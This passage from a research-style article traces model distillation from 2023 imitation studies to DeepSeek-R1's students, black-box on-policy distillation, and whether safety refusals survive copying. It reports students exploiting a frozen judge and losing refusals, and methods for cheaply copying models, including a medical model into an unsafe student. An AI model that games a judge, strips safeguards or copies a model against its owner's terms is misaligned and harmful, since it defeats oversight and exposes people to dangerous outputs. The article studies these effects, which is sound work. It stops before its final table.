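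The raters could have missed this because they were crowd workers without expert knowledge, paid by the task, who had little chance of catching factual errors. Gudibande and colleagues had already removed coding prompts from the human test because the workers couldn't judge them reliably. In one example, a copy explained a technical point about reinforcement learning in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

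The group also measured style directly by comparing the copies' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so the last column compares two sets of ChatGPT's own answers.

| Measure | Plain LLaMA | Copy, 20M tokens | Copy, 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
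| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation of answer length with ChatGPT's | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The student had fully adopted the authoritative tone at the smallest amount of data shown. Its use of lists took more data to develop but ended up within two points of ChatGPT's consistency with itself. The imitation data clearly taught the student ChatGPT's style.

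### Covered and uncovered tasks

Gudibande and colleagues didn't conclude that imitation always fails. They also tried imitating ChatGPT only on Natural Questions. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions similar to ten examples, with short answers, and trained LLaMA on those. The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
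|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad conversations made both models worse. Training on the narrow set closed 5 points of the 14-point gap between the smaller model and ChatGPT, and 7 points of the 11-point gap for the larger one. So imitation improved the skill that the training data covered and left the others unchanged or made them worse.

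I would be wrong to read the narrow result as a transfer of facts, though, and the numbers suggest why.

The 6,000 question-and-answer pairs cover only a small part of Wikipedia, so they can have contained few of the test answers. Training on them probably taught LLaMA to give short, confident answers using facts it had already learned. The drop after the broad training may also be partly due to format, since the test requires short, exact answers and the conversations teach long, chatty ones. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

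They also caution that ChatGPT's developers may have trained it on some of the test material, which would inflate its lead, and that the experiments used only supervised fine-tuning and simple ways of collecting prompts. A copier could also have the teacher grade the student's attempts.

Krishna and colleagues' copies started from the same pretrained model as their targets, but ChatGPT's base model was stronger than anything a copier could download in 2023. Gudibande and colleagues therefore expected companies with better base models to keep their lead, and companies that fine-tune a public model on private data to be easier to imitate.

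### Why a student may learn to guess

They favour the explanation that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and ability, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to bring them out. Their imitation data were about a thousandth the size of a pretraining set, far too little to make up for what LLaMA had not learned in pretraining. A few thousand examples are enough to teach a tone or a layout because the same pattern appears in nearly all of them, whereas a fact about one minor politician may appear only once.

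Training a student on facts it doesn't have could also do harm. Suppose the teacher correctly says which county an obscure village is in, and the student, before this training, gives that county a probability of 1%. The loss from the first section, −log p, is then large, and training pushes the probability up. The student can raise it by memorising this village, or by becoming more willing to name some county whenever anyone asks about a village. This willingness carries over to similar questions, including those where the student has no idea. The teacher's text doesn't show which answers the student could have produced by itself, so the student learns to answer as confidently as the teacher even when it lacks the teacher's knowledge. John Schulman of OpenAI, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg had all made versions of this argument.

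It was still a conjecture in 2023. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested it on a Google base model, PaLM 2-S, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each factual question many times, with ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the right answer never came up. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested them on other questions.

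The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on the test questions fell, roughly in a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · k − 8.3 · u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known facts and half is unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%, when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. Accuracy drops to 36.4% once it has learned the unknown facts too.

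In the extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts until it had memorised them all. It then correctly answered just 55.8% of the questions that the base model had reliably got right, compared with 95.5% after equally long training on the natural mixture of facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points as a model learned new facts, but stayed level in a control without the new facts.

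This evidence supports the argument about guessing, but it applies only loosely to Alpaca and similar models. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the unknown facts did almost no damage if training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data. Gudibande and colleagues made only one pass, so memorised facts probably explain little of the drop in their models' scores. Gekhman and colleagues also trained on short answers to trivia questions, which did not come from a teacher model.

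### A thousand examples without a teacher

If fine-tuning mostly teaches style, a copier may hardly need the model being copied. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and answers. Most came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. They also trained a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca on all 52,000 of Alpaca's examples. On 300 test prompts, human judges tended to prefer the first model, also called LIMA, to this Alpaca. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

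Zhou and colleagues called their explanation the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. Their main evidence was human preference ratings, which had also made the copies of ChatGPT look more capable than they were, so it supports the claim about format better than the claim about capabilities.

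Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) finds that the shallow part of what alignment training adds accounts for much of the gain, especially in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but not for all of it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much extra information a model needs to do a task well, using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model's weights. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough. But base models often needed megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores, while instruction-trained models needed far less. An ability can therefore be present in a base model but take a lot of extra information to bring out, so a weak score after light fine-tuning doesn't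 prove that the base model lacked it.

### Orca and richer answers

*Orca*, a June 2023 paper by Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft, offered a different reply. It accepted that existing copies had learned their teachers' style without their reasoning, and blamed the training data. Alpaca's training answers were short, and a student model that sees only "the answer is 42" has to work out the reasoning itself.

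Orca prompted its teacher models for longer answers. It took prompts from a large public collection of language tasks and added instructions to think step by step or justify the answer. ChatGPT wrote about 5 million of the answers and GPT-4 about 1 million. The student, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, trained on ChatGPT's answers first and then on GPT-4's.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7, against 48.9 for ChatGPT and 23.3 for the Vicuna model of the same size. On AGIEval, which uses questions from exams such as the American law school admission test, Orca scored 41.7, against 29.3 for Vicuna, 47.2 for ChatGPT and 62.0 for GPT-4. Both benchmarks were scored automatically, so a confident tone could not have produced Orca's gains.

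However, the comparison with Vicuna can't show that the explanations were responsible, because Orca also trained on far more data (about 6 million examples, against Vicuna's 70,000 conversations) and on a different kind of prompt. Orca's prompts were mostly academic language tasks, and the tests were academic too, many of them multiple choice. Given the False Promise results, a student should improve most on tasks like those in its training data. Matching ChatGPT on one such benchmark is also a much smaller claim than matching it as an assistant. Part of the evaluation again used GPT-4 as the judge, with Vicuna's 80 questions.

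Orca still weakened the case against imitation. Gudibande and colleagues had said that broad imitation would require an enormous and more varied dataset, and Orca moved in that direction by training on a few million answers instead of tens of thousands.

### The view at the end of 2023

By the end of the year most researchers had given up the idea, common in the spring, that cheap copies would soon leave closed models with no advantage. They generally thought that a copier with text-only access could quickly reproduce a chatbot's tone, layout and readiness to follow instructions, and could teach its model a narrow skill with data aimed at it. They thought general knowledge, coding and problem solving depended on the base model. Orca's results were an exception, which people could attribute to the amount of data or the choice of tests.

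The part about problem solving did not last. Student models later trained on long worked solutions made large gains in mathematics and coding. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes models that show their full reasoning as highly vulnerable to unauthorised distillation.

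## Late 2024 to 2025: reasoning traces and the DeepSeek dispute

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers call this working a reasoning trace or chain of thought. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 placed among the top 500 American students in a qualifying exam for the country's mathematical olympiad, and it credited large-scale reinforcement learning for the ability. Copiers could have trained on the traces, which were a new kind of text for them, but OpenAI decided not to show them.

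### What a trace adds to an answer

One maths problem in the training data of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, starts from the smallest possible value of

√(1² + a₁²) + √(3² + a₂²) + … + √((2n − 1)² + aₙ²)

where the a's are positive numbers that add up to 17. It asks which n makes that value a whole number. The answer is 12, and a student that trains on the answer alone gets two digits to imitate.

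The trace in the data runs to several pages. It represents each term as the hypotenuse of a right triangle, includes an attempt at calculus, and arrives at a minimum value of √(n⁴ + 289). If that equals a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The only usable factorization is 1 × 289, which gives m = 145 and n² = 144, so n = 12. The trace also includes a recheck of a result that looked too simple, and it ends by substituting 12 into the formula to confirm the answer.

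The sequence-level loss described in the first section adds up one term per token, so every step of the trace adjusts the student. The average maths example in DeepSeek's data had 6,094 tokens. By comparison, an answer in the AIME, an American school competition that researchers use to test models, is a whole number from 0 to 999, or at most about ten bits of information.

A trace also avoids some of the guessing problem that the 2023 copies had. If a student gives the answer "12" a probability of 1%, training on the answer alone raises that probability without showing the student how to reach it. A trace breaks the solution into small steps, and a student pretrained on a lot of mathematics probably already gives most of those steps a reasonable probability. Training then mainly affects which step the student takes next and how often it goes back to check. Orca's teachers also wrote explanations,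 but these were finished versions without the false starts.

### OpenAI hides o1's traces

OpenAI showed o1's users a model-written summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. The company said it wanted to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning, so it could not train the traces to follow its policies, and it did not want users to read traces that lacked this training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. According to the newsletter post *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, the competitive reason included protection against distillation, since a rival who could read the traces could train a smaller model on them.

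Hiding the trace meant that paying customers could no longer check the model's working, and OpenAI acknowledged that this had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught the model to repeat useful ideas from the hidden trace in its visible answer. A copier who asked o1 for a maths solution therefore still got a finished solution and a summary, but not the reasoning that produced them.

Two months later, a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University tested how far a copier could get with o1's output. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) started from Qwen2.5-Math-72B, Alibaba's open-weight maths model with 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it first on ordinary solutions that another model had made longer and more detailed, then on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1's API. They withheld some details of how they collected the o1 solutions, citing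 OpenAI's terms of use.

The student solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini, a smaller model in the same family. On MATH, a set of 500 competition problems, the student scored 87.2%, against 85.5% for o1-preview and 90.0% for o1-mini. The AIME comparison leaves out the student's score before it trained on o1's solutions, so it is unclear how much that training helped. Still, hiding the raw trace did not stop a university group from building a student that could compete with o1-preview on these tests.

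Huang and colleagues also trained a general-purpose Qwen model on 10,750 examples, half of them translated into Chinese, to see whether the maths solutions helped with other tasks. Its ratings on two sets of general prompts rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2, but its factual knowledge did not improve. Its score went from 10.6 to 10.4 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and fell from 69.1 to 62.7 on a general test of facts in Chinese. This matches the result from 2023, when copies of ChatGPT picked up its style but not its knowledge.

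The group published partly in protest, because they believed other teams were distilling o1 without saying so and presenting the results as technical progress. They also warned that a student model could not get past the limits of its teacher.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made the clearest measurement of what full traces can teach when it distilled its own model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards only for correct final answers and the right format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in several further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

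Midway through training, DeepSeek had the model attempt a large set of problems several times each and kept only the correct attempts. It also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly in maths and code, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other general tasks. The 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. The largest set in the *False Promise* experiments had 150 million tokens.

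DeepSeek used this text in R1's own training and then to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Meta Llama families. It trained the smaller models with supervised fine-tuning for two or three passes through the data, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

DeepSeek compared the students with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time that did not write long traces. That comparison did not include the student models before distillation. A pre-distillation score for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model comes from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), discussed below. The table also includes GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions on which specialists with doctorates scored 69.7%. All figures are percentages.

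| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the R1 text** | | | |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 |
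| **DeepSeek-R1, final version** | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| **Not trained on the R1 text** | | | |
| Qwen, 32 billion, instruction-tuned | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 |

The score of 26.7 is not strictly comparable with the rest. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the model one attempt per problem, while DeepSeek averaged the results of 64 attempts on the AIME. DeepSeek's student also started from the base version of Qwen rather than the instruction-tuned one. But these differences are far too small to explain a gap of 46 points.

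Scores depended heavily on the student's size. The same 800,000 examples took a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 28.9% on the AIME and a 671-billion-parameter model to 78.1%. Distillation also helped more on the AIME than on GPQA. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Distillation raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen's score by about 46 points on the AIME but only 13 on GPQA. Science questions depend more on facts learned in pretraining, which a method for working through problems cannot supply. That would also explain why the 70-billion-parameter Llama beat the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on GPQA but not on the AIME.

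The Qwen model learned more from R1's traces than from its own trial and error. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science problems, and it scored 47.0% on the AIME, about 26 points below the student trained on R1's traces. DeepSeek also considered distillation more economical. It expected that reinforcement learning would further improve students after distillation, but left the experiment to others.

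Every small student scored below the final R1 on all three tests, which fits the warning about teachers' limits. The limit isn't strict, though. DeepSeek collected the traces from a version of R1 that had finished only its first round of reinforcement learning, and that version scored 74.0% on the AIME. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 78.1% after training on the filtered traces. The difference is only about one problem in 30, but a student could plausibly score slightly higher than its teacher if it trains only on the teacher's successes.

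DeepSeek trained all the students on text alone, although it owned the teacher and could have used the teacher's probabilities. It also had every trace in full, could check the answers and discard bad examples, and was not restricted by terms of use. The table therefore shows how much students can learn from text when the teacher's owner cooperates. A customer of o1, who got summaries and finished solutions, had much less to work with.

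DeepSeek released R1 with open weights under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone could now run it and collect its complete reasoning traces without breaking a contract.

### Small sets of traces

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how few traces a student model needs. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API returned its reasoning, write a trace and an answer for each. They then removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favoring longer traces.

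Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 high-end GPUs. The student, s1-32B, improved from 26.7% to 50.0% on the AIME, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA. The researchers then raised the AIME score to 56.7% by adding the word "Wait" to the model's trace when it tried to finish, which made it keep working. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", reread the word after the "Wait" and found the third. The teacher scored 60.0% on the AIME.

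Choosing the examples well mattered more than having a lot of them. Training on the selected 1,000 examples gave 50.0% on the AIME, compared with 36.7% for a random 1,000 from the same pool. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% but took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. Because the test has only 30 problems, the true difference between the full pool and the selected 1,000 could be anywhere from 13 points in favor of the smaller set to 20 points in favor of the larger one.

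A grading model marked 53.6% of the 1,000 traces correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process. The student still improved a lot, which suggests it was learning how to approach problems, and a trace can show that even when its answer is wrong.

They gave the same explanation as LIMA, that pretraining had already exposed the model to huge amounts of reasoning and the 1,000 examples activated an ability it had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) says more firmly that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights. This must be partly right, since 1,000 traces can't contain much mathematics. But the ability was not entirely latent. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student trained on 800 times as many examples and scored 22.6 points higher on the AIME than s1-32B did without the "Wait" trick. Muennighoff and colleagues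 left open whether 1,000 examples could ever match that.

The *s1* paper's comparison with other 32-billion-parameter models shows that the teacher matters too. A model trained on 17,000 examples from R1 scored 63.3% on the AIME. Another, trained on 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 43.3%, lower than s1-32B, which was trained on 1,000 examples.

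The strongest model a copier can query is not always the best teacher. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of how to build training sets for reasoning models, changed the teacher while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. QwQ-32B was the best teacher tried, and its students beat those of the earlier DeepSeek-R1 by 1.9% on code and 2.6% on maths. R1 is nonetheless the stronger model, beating QwQ-32B by 9% on a set of competitive programming problems, 8% on GPQA and 23% on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

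The style of the traces may be part of the reason. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compares six teachers and notes that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models write short traces while R1's are more detailed. Some styles may be easier for a student with limited capacity to continue. For a copier, a legally available open-weight model with full traces can be as good a teacher as a stronger model, at least for maths and code.

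### The accusation against DeepSeek

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1, as *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* records. The accusation became public at the end of January 2025, when OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected DeepSeek had carried out, but gave no details. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had seen people they believed might have links to DeepSeek take a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024.

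The companies made these claims about account activity without publishing the account records, the prompts or the number of queries, so outsiders could not check whether the accounts belonged to DeepSeek. The reports also did not show whether DeepSeek trained a model on the data, or which one.

In a revised version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek wrote that R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It added that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not intentionally included OpenAI-generated text in the final phase of pretraining.

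If this is accurate, R1 learned something from OpenAI's models, but from text that other people had posted online. No limit on API accounts would have prevented that. Such text also makes resemblance weak evidence that a developer queried OpenAI's models, because a model trained on thousands of ChatGPT answers from the web may sound like ChatGPT even if its developer never sent OpenAI a query.

The statement's denial covers only the web pages used in pretraining. R1's later fine-tuning included about 200,000 examples that were not reasoning tasks. DeepSeek took some of them from the fine-tuning data of its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, and the denial does not settle where that data came from.

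The strongest version of the accusation, that R1's reasoning was a copy of o1's, is hard to reconcile with the training results, and OpenAI was hiding o1's raw traces. R1-Zero reached 77.9% on the AIME through reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer and the format, and the same method improved models that DeepSeek had not built. However, DeepSeek believed that its base model's pretraining data contained a good deal of reasoning, which helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from, and some of that reasoning could have come from OpenAI's models.

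DeepSeek tested this possibility with Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that could not have trained on o1's output because it was released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. So reinforcement learning can produce longer and better reasoning without o1's output. The experiment can't rule out older ChatGPT answers in the Qwen data, and it doesn't show what DeepSeek trained its own models on.

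No one has proved that DeepSeek collected large amounts of OpenAI's output through the API, that it trained on that output, or that R1 would have been noticeably worse without it. DeepSeek faced further accusations in 2026.

### Learning from the student's own attempts

All the students described so far learned by imitating the teacher's text, so they never saw their own typical mistakes in training. On-policy distillation trains a student on its own answers, but it normally needs the teacher's probabilities to grade them.

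Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found a way around this at Microsoft. They trained a second model as a judge, which compares the student's attempts with the teacher's text. The procedure has five steps:

1. The copier collects the teacher's answer to each prompt once. Chi and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts.
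2. The student trains on these answers in the ordinary way for one pass. The judge, which starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for a single score, learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
3. The student writes eight answers of its own to a prompt, and the judge scores them.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
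5. The judge trains on the new attempts, so it keeps up as the student improves, and the process returns to step 3.

If D(t) is the judge's score for the teacher's answer and D(s) its score for the student's, the judge's loss is

L = − log σ(D(t) − D(s))

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When the judge scores the teacher at 2 and the student at 0, σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. When it scores both the same, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, which means the judge can't tell them apart. The student tries to bring the judge to that point.

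Step 5 is necessary. When Chi and colleagues froze the judge, the student learned to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 training steps and began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's.

They tested the students by having GPT-4o write a reference answer to each prompt and then score the student's answer against it. A score of 50 means GPT-4o rated the two equally. The first test set used the same kind of chat prompts as the training data, and the second, Dolly, came from a different collection. GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, scored 51.7 on the first and 49.8 on the second.

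| Student | Chat: before | Chat: plain fine-tuning | Chat: with judge | Dolly: before | Dolly: plain fine-tuning | Dolly: with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 45.8 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| Llama 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 48.8 |

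Over all four test sets, training with a judge beat plain fine-tuning by between 0.5 and 2.2 points. On Dolly, which tested unfamiliar prompts, plain fine-tuning made all three Qwen models slightly worse, while training with a judge improved them. The plainly fine-tuned student also shared more exact word sequences with GPT-5-Chat but scored lower, which suggests that it had copied the teacher's phrases more than the quality of its answers. Human raters also favored the judge-trained student, preferring it more than half the time in almost all comparisons and preferring the alternative less than 30% of the time.

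Chi and colleagues concluded that their 14-billion-parameter student had become comparable to GPT-5-Chat, and on this test it scored 52.1 against GPT-5-Chat's 51.7. But the same Qwen model scored 50.0 before distillation, only 1.7 points below GPT-5-Chat. GPT-4 had already rated Vicuna too highly in 2023, and GPT-4o appears to have been just as generous here. The student's answers were also a third longer than the teacher's on average, which may have raised its score. None of the four test sets measures long mathematical reasoning.

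Later papers tried to fix technical weaknesses in the method. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, noticed that the judge learns to separate the teacher's answers from the student's, while the student learns from differences in the judge's scores for its own eight attempts. A judge can separate teacher from student perfectly and still give all eight attempts nearly the same score. The training procedure divides the score differences by their spread, so when both are tiny it mostly amplifies noise. In one run, about 8.5% of the groups of eight had a spread below 15% of the usual size, and this did not improve with more training. They added a penalty that pushes the judge to spread out its scores, which cut the figure to under 2%.

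At Meta, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, addressed a judge's loss of skills during training. If the student stops making up facts for a while and starts refusing to answer, the judge's examples from the student are all refusals. The judge then gradually loses its ability to penalise invented facts, and the student may start producing them again. Ma and colleagues stored the student's earlier attempts and drew half of the judge's comparisons from them, which added 1.0 to 2.0 points over training with fresh attempts only. Chen and colleagues, whose method from the first section has no judge, reported about the same quality in a tenth of the training time.

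These methods need no more from the teacher than plain fine-tuning does. The copier collects each answer once and does the extra work on its own computers. For Chi and colleagues' largest student, that work took 30 hours on 16 GPUs. Ma and colleagues did not have to collect answers, because they trained on 192,014 that Chi and colleagues had released. Capping the number of queries therefore can't stop a copier from getting more out of the answers it already has.

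## 2025 and 2026: whether safeguards and hidden traits are copied too

A copier usually wants the teacher's abilities and has little use for its refusals. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), warned that models built through illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning protections that stop people from using a model to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. On the same day in February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that students can keep a teacher's coding ability while learning little or none of its safety training. Neither document reported an experiment, but researchers have run several that bear on the claim. Students often refuse less after distillation, but not always, and sometimes the teacher has little to do with it.

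### Why refusals may not reach the copy

Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it turns down dangerous requests. Providers also use filters and account monitoring, which are separate software that checks prompts and answers and can block either. A copier's training data consists of answers, so a student model can't learn the filters from it.

A student model can learn refusals if its training data contains them. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of political censorship in DeepSeek-R1, tested the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output on 10,030 sensitive prompts. Given a prompt involving Tiananmen Square, one student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and referred the user to the official documentation, a stock reply it had evidently picked up from the teacher.

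A copier who asks for maths solutions and code will collect very few refusals. If the copier sends no dangerous requests, the student gets no information about how the teacher handles them. Cleaning the data may also remove any refusals that do turn up, since a copier who keeps only correct solutions discards refusals along with wrong answers.

The student may also start with refusals of its own, and fine-tuning can weaken them even when all the training data is harmless. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured this by training small instruction-tuned models from three families on Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions with reference answers. Some students learned only from the reference answers, while others also learned from the probabilities of a larger model in the same family.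 The examples were either plain text or in chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's turn from the model's.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with on two benchmarks.

| Student and benchmark | Before training | Reference answers only, chat format | With a teacher, chat format | With a teacher, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
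| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |

The second column matters most because no teacher was involved. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench more than tripled after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples, and adding a teacher made no difference. Only Llama on HarmBench got much worse with a teacher than without one. The plain format did less damage but also improved students' instruction-following less. On two other benchmarks, no student complied with more than 13% of requests in any version, so the size of the loss depends a lot on the test.

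### The medical study

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) made an unsafe copy of Meditron-7B, a medical language model, using only text access. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical collections and randomly selected 25,000 of the question–answer pairs for training. By design, the data contained no harmful questions, refusals or safety labels. They used these pairs to fine-tune Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which took 16 GPU-hours and, they estimated, cost about $12.

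They then sent 50 harmful medical requests to the teacher, the student and the untuned Llama 3. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked each reply as safe or unsafe. For a larger test, they had another model write 5,000 variations on such requests.

| Model | Unsafe replies, 50 requests | Unsafe replies, 5,000 requests | Answered instead of refusing, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron (teacher) | 66% | 48.9% | 14% |
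| Llama 3, untuned | 46% | 47.7% | 78% |
| Student | 86% | 65.3% | 94% |

The student was less safe than both its teacher and its own starting point. It gave unsafe replies to ten requests that the teacher had handled safely, and the reverse never happened. More training data increased the share of unsafe replies, from 76% after 5,000 training pairs to 86% after 10,000.

However, this is weaker evidence of lost safeguards than it looks, because untuned Llama 3 already answered 78% of the harmful requests, so the student had few refusals to lose. The teacher was not very safe either, and its two scores are hard to reconcile. If it answered only 14% of the requests but gave unsafe replies to 66%, at least half of its replies counted as both refusals and unsafe.

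The study also lacks a control student trained on medical answers from textbooks or doctors, so it is unclear whether Meditron's answers caused the change or whether any medical fine-tuning would have done the same. The results from Dolly make the second explanation plausible.

Jahan and Sun also did not show that the student had acquired the teacher's medical ability. They did not report scores on a medical exam. On harmless questions, the student's answers scored 0.42 for similarity to the teacher's, on a scale that runs up to 1, while the untuned Llama 3's answers scored 0.50. Their discussion quotes higher figures for the student's similarity to the teacher, but in their results those figures are for its similarity to the untuned model.

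### Students that kept their refusals

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, found almost no loss of safeguards in a similar set-up. They trained control students on an intact teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, then gave the students 100 harmful requests. A Llama 2 student complied with 2% of the requests and its teacher with 1%, while a Qwen student complied with 6% and its teacher with 4%.

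The student and teacher in this experiment were the same model, so the student was learning to write answers much like its own, which probably changed its weights very little. The medical student model had to learn a different model's answers in a specialist field, from 25 times as many examples. Harmless data can therefore leave refusals intact, but the risk of losing them probably grows the more training changes the student.

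### Refusals in distilled reasoning models

Researchers can test this on models that people use, such as the students DeepSeek released. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California and Cisco, compared the largest of these students with Llama 3.3, the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned to make it. GPT-4o judged whether each reply to a harmful request was safe. The table shows the percentage of safe replies.

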